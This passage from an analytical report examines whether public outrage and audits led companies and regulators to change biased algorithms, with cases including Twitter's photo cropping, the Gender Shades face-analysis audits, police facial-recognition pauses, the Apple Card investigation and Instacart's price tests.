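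- Women against men: 8 percentage points in favour of women, so the model chose the woman about 58% of the time.
- White against Black people: 4 points in favour of white people.
- White against Black women: 7 points in favour of white women.
- White against Black men: 2 points in favour of white men.

The margin of error was one percentage point, but this accounts only for the random choice of pairs. There were just 213 photographs of white women, so the error could be larger for the pictures people actually post.

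The users were right that the algorithm favoured white faces, but their examples made the bias look much larger than it was. In the best-known test, the preview showed Mitch McConnell rather than Barack Obama in every arrangement. The model always selects the highest score, even if the next one is almost as high. The same two photographs can therefore give the same winner every time, so repeating the test with them adds little evidence. Yee and colleagues call this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. They argue that it makes small differences in score more harmful, because everyone who posts a popular picture gets the same crop.

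The racial gap also depended on how they ran the test. When the model scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, it favoured Black men instead of white men, and the gap between white and Black women shrank. It still favoured women over men. One possible reason is contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. A Twitter user who had tested 92 pairs of faces on white backgrounds found that the algorithm favoured Black people. So two users could test the same system honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

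Users had also complained that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and the crop missed the head in no more than three pictures in each group. In those few, it usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. The check was small, and they call it preliminary, but it did not support the complaint.

Twitter could have adjusted the algorithm until it chose every group equally often. Yee and colleagues advised removing it instead, because even a perfectly balanced algorithm would decide for people how they appeared. In March 2021, Twitter began testing a version of its iPhone and Android apps that showed photographs of standard proportions in full. The feedback was good, and Twitter had released the change to everyone by 19 May. Li and colleagues write that Twitter removed the algorithm altogether, but the company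 said only that the change reduced its dependence on the algorithm and that further improvements were coming. This fits "removal of a feature" in the first section's list of outcomes, at least for ordinary photographs on phones.

Twitter then published the code and invited outsiders to look for other harms in a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021. According to Li and colleagues, this was the software industry's first "bias bounty". The name comes from the rewards that companies offer for reporting security flaws. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed the publication as a step forward but said companies also need their own teams to look for bias and harm, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

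### Did the outrage cause the change?

Li and colleagues attribute Twitter's change largely to publicity. The order of events supports that explanation much better here than in the ImageNet case, where the clean-up began before the outrage. Twitter had used the algorithm for two years and believed its tests showed no bias. Thirteen days after Madland's thread, it promised to rely on the algorithm less. The larger audit can't explain that promise, because Twitter had not yet finished it. Yee and colleagues also say their research questions came from users' complaints.

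Twitter might eventually have dropped its automatic photo cropping anyway, since people liked seeing whole pictures. It also had an interest in presenting itself as a company that listens. But it probably would not have acted when it did without the outrage.

The fix was also unusually easy, because Twitter could just show the whole photograph. Cropping kept the feed tidy, but Twitter did not sell it, and people could use the site without it. No contract prevented the change, and nobody had lost a job or a loan because of a bad crop, so Twitter had no past decisions to reverse or victims to compensate. The algorithm that decides which posts people see would have been far harder to give up, because a social network depends on it.

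### Zoom

Madland's thread began as a complaint about Zoom. The software failed to recognise a Black colleague's face when he used a virtual background, though it recognised Madland's, according to *Zoom, Twitter Failures Highlight Discriminatory Impact of Facial Recognition* (2020) by EPIC, a US privacy group. Zoom responded with a private call. EPIC used the Zoom and Twitter faults to argue for a halt to face surveillance.

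A call may be the quickest way to help one customer, but it gives everybody else no test results and no promise or deadline to hold the company to. It is unclear what Zoom changed as a result. By June 2021, video-call companies were advertising features for people with darker skin, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Skin in the game* (2021). Google, for example, was about to add a tool to Meet that brightened people who appeared too dark against their surroundings. Competition for customers may therefore have encouraged improvements across the industry, whether or not people were still angry.

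Complaints about Zoom continued. In *Zoom does not recognize black people hair*, an undated post on Zoom's developer forum, a user reports that a virtual background cut off a Black colleague's hair and made her look bald. In *Video tools for darker skin tones*, posted on Zoom's community site in December 2025, another user says that the lighting tools leave people with darker skin either too dark or overexposed. These are individual complaints about different faults, so they do not show how often the software fails or whether Zoom fixed the problem that Madland described.

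Zoom faced a harder technical problem than Twitter. Virtual backgrounds require software that separates people from their surroundings, so Zoom had to improve that software or give up a feature customers wanted. It was also under less pressure, because nobody could reproduce the fault by posting two photographs. The two responses therefore don't show that one company cared more than the other.

### Six ways to resist

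Pi and colleagues looked more broadly at how operators respond. They found 87 disputes in an incident database, earlier studies and the news, and kept the 43 that involved specific demands. They stopped adding cases when these revealed nothing new. This is a reasonable way to identify the kinds of response, but it can't show how common each one is among all disputes.

The people making the demands fell into four groups. Individuals who had suffered harm mostly complained or sued. Public-interest groups supported them or acted for the wider public, especially where the harm was spread over many people. Unions, professional associations and employees often objected before any harm had occurred. The fourth group was regulators, who sometimes lack the power to enforce their decisions and so have to press for change.

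Disputes concerned anything from a single wrong output to the design of a system, its use for a particular purpose, how an organisation ran it and even the data centres behind it. They often grew, beginning with one bad decision and moving on to the system that produced it.

Pi and colleagues identify six ways operators resist or limit their accountability, and many operators used more than one. The numbers below come from their list of cases.

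| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity. |
| Denying or downplaying harm | 15 | Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, at first left out of its report that a car had dragged a pedestrian. |
| Restricting challenges | 9 | The face-search company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. |
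| Justifying the algorithm | 20 | Stanford said it had meant to create an "ethical and equitable process" after its algorithm left most frontline doctors in training out of the first COVID-19 vaccinations. |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | The insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what patients suing it could learn about its algorithm. |
| Conceding a little or delaying | 6 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on with the practice. |

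Resistance often fails. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and courts rejected the arguments of Clearview AI and UnitedHealth. Stanford stopped using its algorithm within days. The operator abandoned a system or a plan in 16 of the 43 cases, and in all 16 it had also resisted in at least one of the six ways. A denial is therefore a poor predictor of how a dispute will end. But it makes the other side spend time and money proving the harm, which is hardest for people who have little of either.

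### Tessa and LinkedIn

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. Activists and experts soon found that it gave people with eating disorders tips on losing weight. The charity first denied the problem, and one of its vice-presidents accused a user of making it up. It admitted the problem only after others had confirmed it and public criticism had grown, and by June it had withdrawn the chatbot. Tessa gave dangerous advice rather than treating groups unequally, but the dispute shows that a denial can fail when, as here, other people can see what the system says, the harm is obvious, and the organization can simply switch it off.

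A company's denial is much harder to disprove when users can't see how its system reaches its results. In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began testing whether the site showed their posts to fewer people than men's. Some changed the gender on their profiles to male, and several reported that many more people then saw their posts. Others asked men to publish the same text and compared how many people each post reached. LinkedIn replied that it does not use gender to determine a post's visibility, and that a difference in reach between two posts does not prove bias.

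LinkedIn had a point about the tests. How many people see a post depends on its subject, its timing, the author's followers and how quickly the first readers react. A woman who changes the gender on her profile and then posts again changes other things too, particularly if she also rewrites her posts in a style she considers more masculine, as some did. A post about the experiment may also attract attention because of its subject. Women whose view counts jumped had more reason to tell others than women who saw no difference.

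But LinkedIn's reply does not rule out bias either. Twitter's cropping model had no information about race or sex, and it still favoured white people and women. A system that ranks posts could similarly favour subjects or ways of writing that are more common among men. The women could therefore be at a disadvantage even if LinkedIn is right that it doesn't use gender.

A better test would randomly label many similar accounts male or female and have them publish the same posts at the same times, which would show whether the label itself matters. To find out whether the system favours a typically male style, researchers would also have to vary the writing while keeping the label the same. LinkedIn has the data to study both questions on a large scale, but its users have only their own viewing figures and those that others choose to share. Even if such a study found bias, LinkedIn could not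 remove its algorithm, as Twitter did, because it needs some way of choosing which posts to show.

### Which disputes end in change

Pi and colleagues recorded at least one real change in 30 of their 43 cases. The operator abandoned something in 16 cases, 15 had new rules or wider changes in how an organisation worked, seven had redress and five had a repair. Some cases had several of these outcomes. Of the other 13, six had only symbolic change or none, and seven were still undecided.

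Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, three of them without any change. These figures are approximate. The researchers list lawsuits over unpaid wages at McDonald's as settled with compensation within a year, for example, but describe them as ongoing in their account of the case. The figure of 30 out of 43 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented disputes, and complaints that get no response usually leave few documents.

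They identify five conditions that helped or hindered change:

- **Clear harm with a clear cause.** People were more likely to get a remedy if they could point to specific damage and to the organisation whose decision had led to it.
- **Allies and visibility.** Coalitions kept disputes in the news and made it more costly for an operator to do nothing, but some large and visible campaigns still failed.
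- **Costs and alternatives.** Operators moved faster if they had something else to use. Character.AI, for example, could introduce age checks and keep its chatbots running for adults.
- **Enforcement.** Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic for training its models on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. Clearview AI, by contrast, has largely avoided paying fines of €95.7 million from European regulators, because it has no office or assets there for them to pursue.
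- **Framing.** A complaint about one person's treatment tended to produce a remedy for that person. To change the system, campaigners usually had to show that the same thing was happening to others.

Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one of these areas can't make up for weakness in another, so even a large coalition will struggle if nobody can enforce a decision. They also think the conditions matter at different times. Early on, people need to show who caused the harm, while after a legal victory or a promise of reform, the main question is whether anyone can make the operator follow through.

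Their comparison of fast and slow cases suggests that operators withdraw a system sooner when they have an inexpensive alternative. Operators withdrew Tessa, Stanford's vaccine algorithm, the British grading algorithm and Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that produced hate speech, within a year. In each case, the harm was immediate, its source was clear and the operator had an inexpensive alternative. The same was true of Twitter's cropping, which is not among the 43 cases. Lee Luda's maker, however, released a new version in 2022.

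The researchers proposed the five conditions to explain disputes whose outcomes they mostly already knew, and they did not test the conditions on new cases. The public record also shows little of what managers discussed in private, so any account of how much weight operators gave to costs is partly a guess.

Although the study covers 43 cases, it provides limited evidence about companies accused of bias. Only 15 cases fall under its heading of bias and the allocation of resources. Ten of those are about public bodies, one is about Stanford, and the other four involve Google, McDonald's, UnitedHealth and Workday. All four company cases are about lawsuits rather than waves of anger online.

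## What happened when researchers published error rates by product name

Researchers measured three companies' face-analysis products before and after publicly naming them, and then measured two products that the first audit had not named. For most other biased algorithms, outsiders can only compare the date of a complaint with the date of a change.

### The first audit

Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, came across the problem as a graduate student at MIT, when the face-tracking software she was using to build an art installation did not work reliably for darker-skinned people. She then submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

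*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured this problem using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, who included many women and had a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

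In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Software developers buy these products and build them into their own applications. The task was to label each face male or female, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The error rates were:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
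| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time, which hid how often they were wrong about darker-skinned women. These women made up 21% of the portraits but more than 60% of each product's errors. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products were wrong nearly 47% of the time.

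Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned people. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs might have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

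### From private notice to re-test

According to *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the disclosure of the error rates followed a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before they tell the public.

1. **Notice.** In December 2017 the three companies received the paper, with all company names left out, and had time to respond.
2. **Publication.** On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the results and named the companies. A website and a video explained the findings to the public, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later.
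3. **New versions.** IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.
4. **Re-test.** On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They added Amazon, which was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first audit.

The error rates covered only the faces that a product detected. Failing to detect a face, one of the faults Buolamwini had first noticed, therefore did not count as an error.

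| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

All three named products improved most for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The repair also made the named products more accurate overall, so it was much easier for the companies to accept than a change that costs the operator revenue.

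### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Researchers still cite the follow-up as evidence that public evaluations can prompt meaningful change, as in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators.

A rough calculation can test whether the whole industry was improving anyway. The average error rate on darker-skinned women at the three named companies fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. The average at the two unnamed companies in 2018 was 26.9%. If publicity had made no difference and all the companies had improved at the same pace, the unnamed companies would have started at an average of 49.4% (26.9 + 22.5), and Amazon alone at 54%. Those rates are far worse than any product's in the 2017 test, so a general improvement of that size is hard to believe.

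But companies don't all update their products at the same time. Amazon and Kairos may have been between updates in August 2018, and without an earlier measurement nobody can tell how fast they were improving. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. IBM's 17.0% was closer to Kairos's result than to Microsoft's, so the contrast between named and unnamed companies depends heavily on Microsoft and Face++.

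Kairos was also an imperfect comparison, because it knew about the first audit and had discussed it publicly. Its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Knowing that the industry had a problem may put less pressure on a company than seeing its own error rate in a newspaper. Kairos was also much smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have needed longer to improve its product.

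IBM said in its reply to the audit that it had already been working on the new version for nine months, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, a page of questions and answers about the project. Work would then have started well before the December notice. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", but that IBM had used it to address her questions. As with the ImageNet team, IBM's word alone is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the new version had a different neural network and half a million new training images, a lot to put together in 66 days. The audit probably had more influence on how IBM tested and presented the new version than on whether IBM built it.

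Microsoft first replied that it had "already taken steps", but did not specify them. In June 2018 it announced a new version, said the update addressed recent concerns about skin tone and gender, and linked to the audit's website. The team had expanded its training and test data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The announcement is better evidence of the audit's influence than IBM's account, though it does not show when the work began. Microsoft also had an unusual connection to the audit, since Gebru had joined its research division by the time the paper came out.

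Face++ had not replied by early February 2018, but its error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 30 percentage points, the largest drop of the three companies. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language statements and American media, so they may have missed a response in Chinese.

### Amazon's turn

The follow-up named Amazon, which allowed a second, rougher comparison. Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, and the company responded by attacking her research methods, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

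Its product changed anyway. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, in October 2019, using 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst group.

| | Gender | Age |
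|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Amazon got the gender wrong in four of 1,600 pictures, an accuracy of 99.75%. The celebrity pictures may have been easier than the portraits of politicians, so the fall from 31.4 points to 0.5 can't be taken as an exact measure of Amazon's progress. But they were hard enough to expose a large gap at Clarifai. Raji and colleagues report that Amazon, like Microsoft, had released a new version in response to the audits. In both comparisons, the companies that researchers had named did much better than those they had not. The second comparison has the same weakness as the first, because nobody had tested Clarifai earlier.

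### Fixing the test or fixing the product

A company that knows how critics will test its product can improve its test results without improving much else about the product. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the portraits to any company or published them as a set before the re-test, but the first paper contained enough information for others to recreate the set.

IBM reported that the new version of its software misclassified only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. The figures differed largely because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, and the researchers counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a developer who uses every answer will get an error rate closer to 17.0%.

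Microsoft and Amazon also did well on gender with new faces in the celebrity test, which suggests that companies had not merely fitted their software to the politicians. The test gives more support to the narrower suspicion that they fixed the task in the headlines and left others alone. When the same products estimated people's ages, the gap between groups was about 29 points, and they were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measured. This goes a little beyond their data, because they had no earlier figures for age. Age is also harder to judge than gender, so the companies may have tried to improve and failed. Clarifai had a smaller gap on age, but that doesn't show it was a better product, because it was right only 55% of the time overall.

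Results also vary with the people in the pictures. In a later audit that used a large collection of Indian faces, Face++ misclassified 14.7% of the women, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This is more than three times its 2018 error rate on darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. The product may not have become worse, since the pictures were different, but the 2018 figure did not hold for everyone.

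A more basic limit is that police officers use face matching, and most of their critics are not worried about software that sorts faces into male and female. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from across the industry on one-to-one matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Raji and Buolamwini cite this result as a warning that progress on one task may not carry over to another.

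### An audit is not the same as outrage

The audit described a precise defect, gave engineers an error rate they could try to reduce, and named the owner of each product. An angry crowd often can't provide these things, and in a user-driven audit people may disagree for weeks about whether there is a fault at all. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, note that none of the three companies in the first audit contested its findings.

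The audit also relied on publicity. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them, because none would want to be the last to improve. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions one day apart, which fits this explanation but could be a coincidence. Such pressure doesn't require public anger, since a developer choosing between Microsoft and IBM can compare the error rates and buy the better product.

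All three companies got both a private warning and public exposure, so the re-test cannot separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would privately warn some companies of their error rates, publicly name others, and measure all of them before and after. Even that would test publicity rather than outrage, since nobody measured how angry the public was about these products in 2018. The case is good evidence that precise public criticism can speed up a repair, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of anger alone.

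### The limits on police use

In June 2020 the same companies went further than repairing their software. IBM abandoned its general-purpose facial recognition products. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a US federal law regulated it. Amazon and Microsoft kept their products on the market for other customers, so their decisions were closer to removing a feature.

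The timing suggests that protests against police violence, rather than the audit, prompted the companies to act. In 2019, about 45 AI researchers signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*, but Amazon kept selling it to them for more than a year. The audit had been public for 28 months when all three companies announced their limits, within weeks of a Minnesota police officer killing George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spreading across the country. Many people still credit the audit. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit of face recognition products, lists IBM's exit among the positive effects of such studies, and press reports collected by MIT News describe the first audit as an inspiration for IBM's decision.

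By 2020 Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the defect that the first audit found, so it can't explain the decision either. Many critics had moved on from accuracy and argued, as Geiger and colleagues describe, that even software that works equally well on everyone could do harm if the police used it mostly in minority neighbourhoods.

So the protests probably determined when the companies acted, and the audit helped determine what they did. By 2020 the audit had given campaigners, shareholders and politicians a well-known reason to distrust the technology, and several had cited it in letters to companies and federal agencies. Without it, the companies might have responded to the protests differently. Local politics also mattered. San Francisco and a handful of other cities had already banned government use of face surveillance, and Crockford, of the Massachusetts branch of the American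 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that Amazon and Microsoft were only catching up.

The biggest change in this case followed protests over police violence, not over an algorithm's error rate. The protests happened to make the police embarrassing to have as customers.

From the start, Amazon's pause let organisations searching for victims of human trafficking keep using Rekognition (Reuters, 2021). In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Congress had still not passed a meaningful law on facial recognition (AI Business, 2021), so Microsoft's condition for returning to the police market remained unmet. In response to the extension, the ACLU (2021) said that the dangers of police use were the same as a year before.

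The status of these limits in 2026 is harder to establish. Amazon's extension had no end date, and the company still sells Rekognition. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, closed two Rekognition features to new customers from 30 April 2026, including streaming video analysis, but its notice, *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, does not mention the police. The promises Microsoft and IBM made in 2020 do not prove what they sell today. All three limits were voluntary, so each company could lift its own. They also never applied to other suppliers, such as Cognitec, whose software British police forces continued to use.

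## How outrage reaches regulators and lawmakers

A company can lift a voluntary limit whenever it likes, but it can't lift a regulator's order or a law. Outrage that reaches regulators or lawmakers can therefore lead to change even at a company that doesn't care what its users think.

Outrage makes regulators more likely to act, partly because they can't inspect everything. The New York State Department of Financial Services, for example, supervises about 1,500 banks and similar institutions and nearly 1,800 insurers, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). A surge in complaints helps its staff decide where to look. News coverage then makes it riskier for officials to do nothing, because they would look negligent if they ignored a famous complaint that proved true. If an existing law covers the alleged harm, the regulator can act at once, without waiting for legislators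 to pass a new one.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

The standard account of this process comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by examining a sample of what an agency does. In "fire alarm" oversight, citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and legislators step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they spend much of their time examining agencies that are doing nothing wrong, whereas a complaint points to a problem that some voters already care about and will credit a legislator for solving.

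The theory is about Congress and agencies, but much of it also applies to regulators and companies. Users of a biased algorithm complain, and the regulator decides whether to respond.

The theory also predicts that officials will hear more from people with large audiences, professional connections or an organisation behind them, because sounding an alarm requires noticing a problem, knowing whom to tell and being difficult to ignore. People who don't know that an algorithm has assessed them are at a disadvantage. Officials also have more to gain from answering an alarm that many voters have heard. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that congressional committees can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, and often do so in response to fire alarms.

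The fire-alarm theory explains why officials rely on complaints, but it doesn't predict which ones they will act on. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that researchers knew much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about why individual legislators decide to intervene.

### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Advertisements said that Apple had created it, "not a bank", but Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, decided who got credit and ran customer service. So when David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter on 7 November that his wife's credit limit was much lower than his, he was criticising Goldman Sachs's decision.

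His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had held credit in the US for far longer than he had, had never paid late, had no debts and had a higher credit score. Staff could not tell her why her limit was so low. The bank also made new customers wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit.

On Saturday 9 November, two days after the first tweet, Linda Lacewell, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, announced an investigation. Hansson's tweets had caught her attention, according to *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019). Li and colleagues also credit other famous people with setting off the dispute, including the musician John Legend and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Wozniak post that Telford reproduces helped spread the story, but it can't have prompted the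 investigation because it dates from 2:06 on Sunday morning, after Lacewell's announcement.

The department could move this fast because it already supervised Goldman Sachs's bank, which has a New York charter, and both state and federal law prohibit lenders from discriminating by sex. When the bank replied that an algorithm scored each applicant individually, Lacewell rejected this defence and pointed out that the state's ban also applies to algorithms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019). Her office may also have been familiar with the subject. The Financial Brand's account of the announcement mentions action against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that allegedly led to worse care for Black patients.

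Goldman Sachs denied on the Sunday that it made decisions based on gender. But within days of the complaints, it reviewed the files of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and Wozniak's wife and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the six-month wait for everyone.

Heinemeier Hansson did not regard her new limit as a victory. An Apple Card manager had said she knew of David's tweets and would raise the limit, but had not really explained why. Heinemeier Hansson wrote that the story was also about how "rich people nearly always get their way", and that women and minorities had complained publicly for years without getting this much attention. Fire-alarm theory would predict this disparity in attention.

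### How New York looked for discrimination

The department looked for both kinds of discrimination that lending law recognises: disparate treatment, in which a lender deliberately uses a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral produces unequal results for a protected group. It read several thousand pages of records, met representatives of both companies and interviewed applicants who had complained. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank deliberately judged women and men by different standards.

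To look for disparate impact, it analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the launch of the card to the first complaints. It used regression, a standard way to separate the effect of one factor from the effects of others. The simplest version of such an analysis would be:

credit outcome = a + b × woman + c × credit characteristics

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the credit characteristics are factors such as income, debt and payment history. The number b is the difference between women and men with the same credit characteristics. If it is close to zero, the lender treats similar women and men similarly. The department reported in March 2021 that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and concluded that it had no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Summaries sometimes mention only half of this conclusion.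 *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists the outcome as no evidence of "deliberate discrimination", which could suggest that the department looked only for intent.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had filed a discrimination complaint with the department. In each case, the bank could name lawful reasons, such as a lower credit score, more debt or missed payments. Lenders assess each applicant's own credit history, but many of these people believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal credit. Spouses' credit histories can differ because, for example, only one may be named on the mortgage, or one may have several credit cards while the other has one. Hansson's comparison was persuasive on Twitter because the couple filed joint tax returns, but a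 lender can learn little about each spouse's credit history from a joint return.

### Objections to the method

Outsiders can't check the analysis because the department did not publish the characteristics it controlled for, its estimates or their margins of error. Goldman Sachs said it had no information on applicants' sex, and the department did not explain how it worked out which applicants were women. Li and colleagues quote Liz O'Sullivan, who wrote in TechCrunch that the audit fell far short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors. She also had "no doubt" that the card's algorithm discriminates, as she believes all credit scoring does. The missing details support her criticism of the audit but not her claim about the algorithm, because she had no access to the data either.

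A more fundamental objection is that comparing people with the same credit characteristics hides any unfairness in the characteristics themselves. Suppose a lender gives $10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and $5,000 to everyone else. If 80% of men but only 50% of women have a long history, men will get $9,000 on average and women $7,500. A regression that controls for credit history will show no difference between men and women, because people with the same history get the same amount.

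The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can reflect and perpetuate inequality, because income, assets and credit history are partly products of past discrimination. An algorithm can therefore systematically disadvantage women, which is how this report defines bias, and still pass the legal test. The department did not publish average credit limits for women and men, so outsiders can't tell whether the Apple Card's algorithm systematically disadvantaged women.

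Critics also attacked the bank's argument that it could not discriminate because it did not know who was a woman. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as a weak defence. Twitter's cropping algorithm also had no information about sex, yet it favoured women.

Leaving out sex can even make matters worse. Suppose women with short credit histories repay more reliably than men with equally short ones. A model given each applicant's sex can learn this, but one without it will give both the same score and underrate the women. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Telford that women do tend to be better credit risks than men with similar incomes. After the Apple Card dispute, the researchers Kelley and Ovchinnikov compared lending models built with and without gender data and found that excluding it increased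 discrimination, according to *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021). *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) therefore recommends that lenders collect such data responsibly and that legislators update the law. This research did not test the Apple Card, so it shows only that a bank could follow the law and still underrate women.

### Winning an investigation and proving bias

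Hansson's story was plausible, and it led to an investigation within two days. The department then spent 16 months examining the bank's own data and did not find what he had alleged. That result does not prove that the algorithm was fair in every sense, but it does show that the opening of an investigation is not proof of bias.

The complaints still led to changes, because the department did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency. US law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not why they set a particular limit. The department said better explanations would have prevented much of the confusion. In June 2020, during talks with the department, Goldman Sachs and Apple introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for improving their credit. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly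 5,000 had got a card. Apple's website also began to explain what data the bank uses.

These changes were voluntary or negotiated, and the department imposed no penalty. None of the changes the department describes altered how the algorithm sets credit limits. By the first section's standard, the two higher limits were redress for two people, and the shorter wait was a repair to the appeals process.

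The outrage probably caused the earliest of these changes. The bank had designed the six-month wait only three months before, and dropped the rule within days of the complaints. The department links the decision to the media scrutiny. The evidence that outrage caused the later programme is weaker, because the programme also brought the bank thousands of new customers.

### Instacart's price tests

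A more recent case, involving the US grocery delivery company Instacart, moved almost as fast. Instacart owned software called Eversight that let shops test different prices on Instacart's customers. On 9 December 2025, Consumer Reports, a consumer group and magazine publisher, and the campaign groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of these tests. They had asked 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time, and used the results from 193. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. The total for the same basket varied by about 7% on average.

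This case shows in unusual detail how anger about an algorithm reaches officials, although it is not evidence of a biased algorithm in the sense used here. The investigation did not establish that anyone's personal data affected the price, and Instacart said it had assigned customers to the price groups at random. Random assignment would make some people pay more without disadvantaging women or any ethnic group, for example.

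Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* gives most of the dates:

- 9 December 2025: on the day of publication, a US senator announces a bill against setting individual prices with personal data. At least 12 members of Congress write to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over the following two weeks.
- 17 December: Reuters reports that the FTC is investigating.
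- 22 December: Instacart ends all item price tests with immediate effect.
- 8 January 2026: New York's attorney general asks Instacart for information under a state law on algorithmic pricing.

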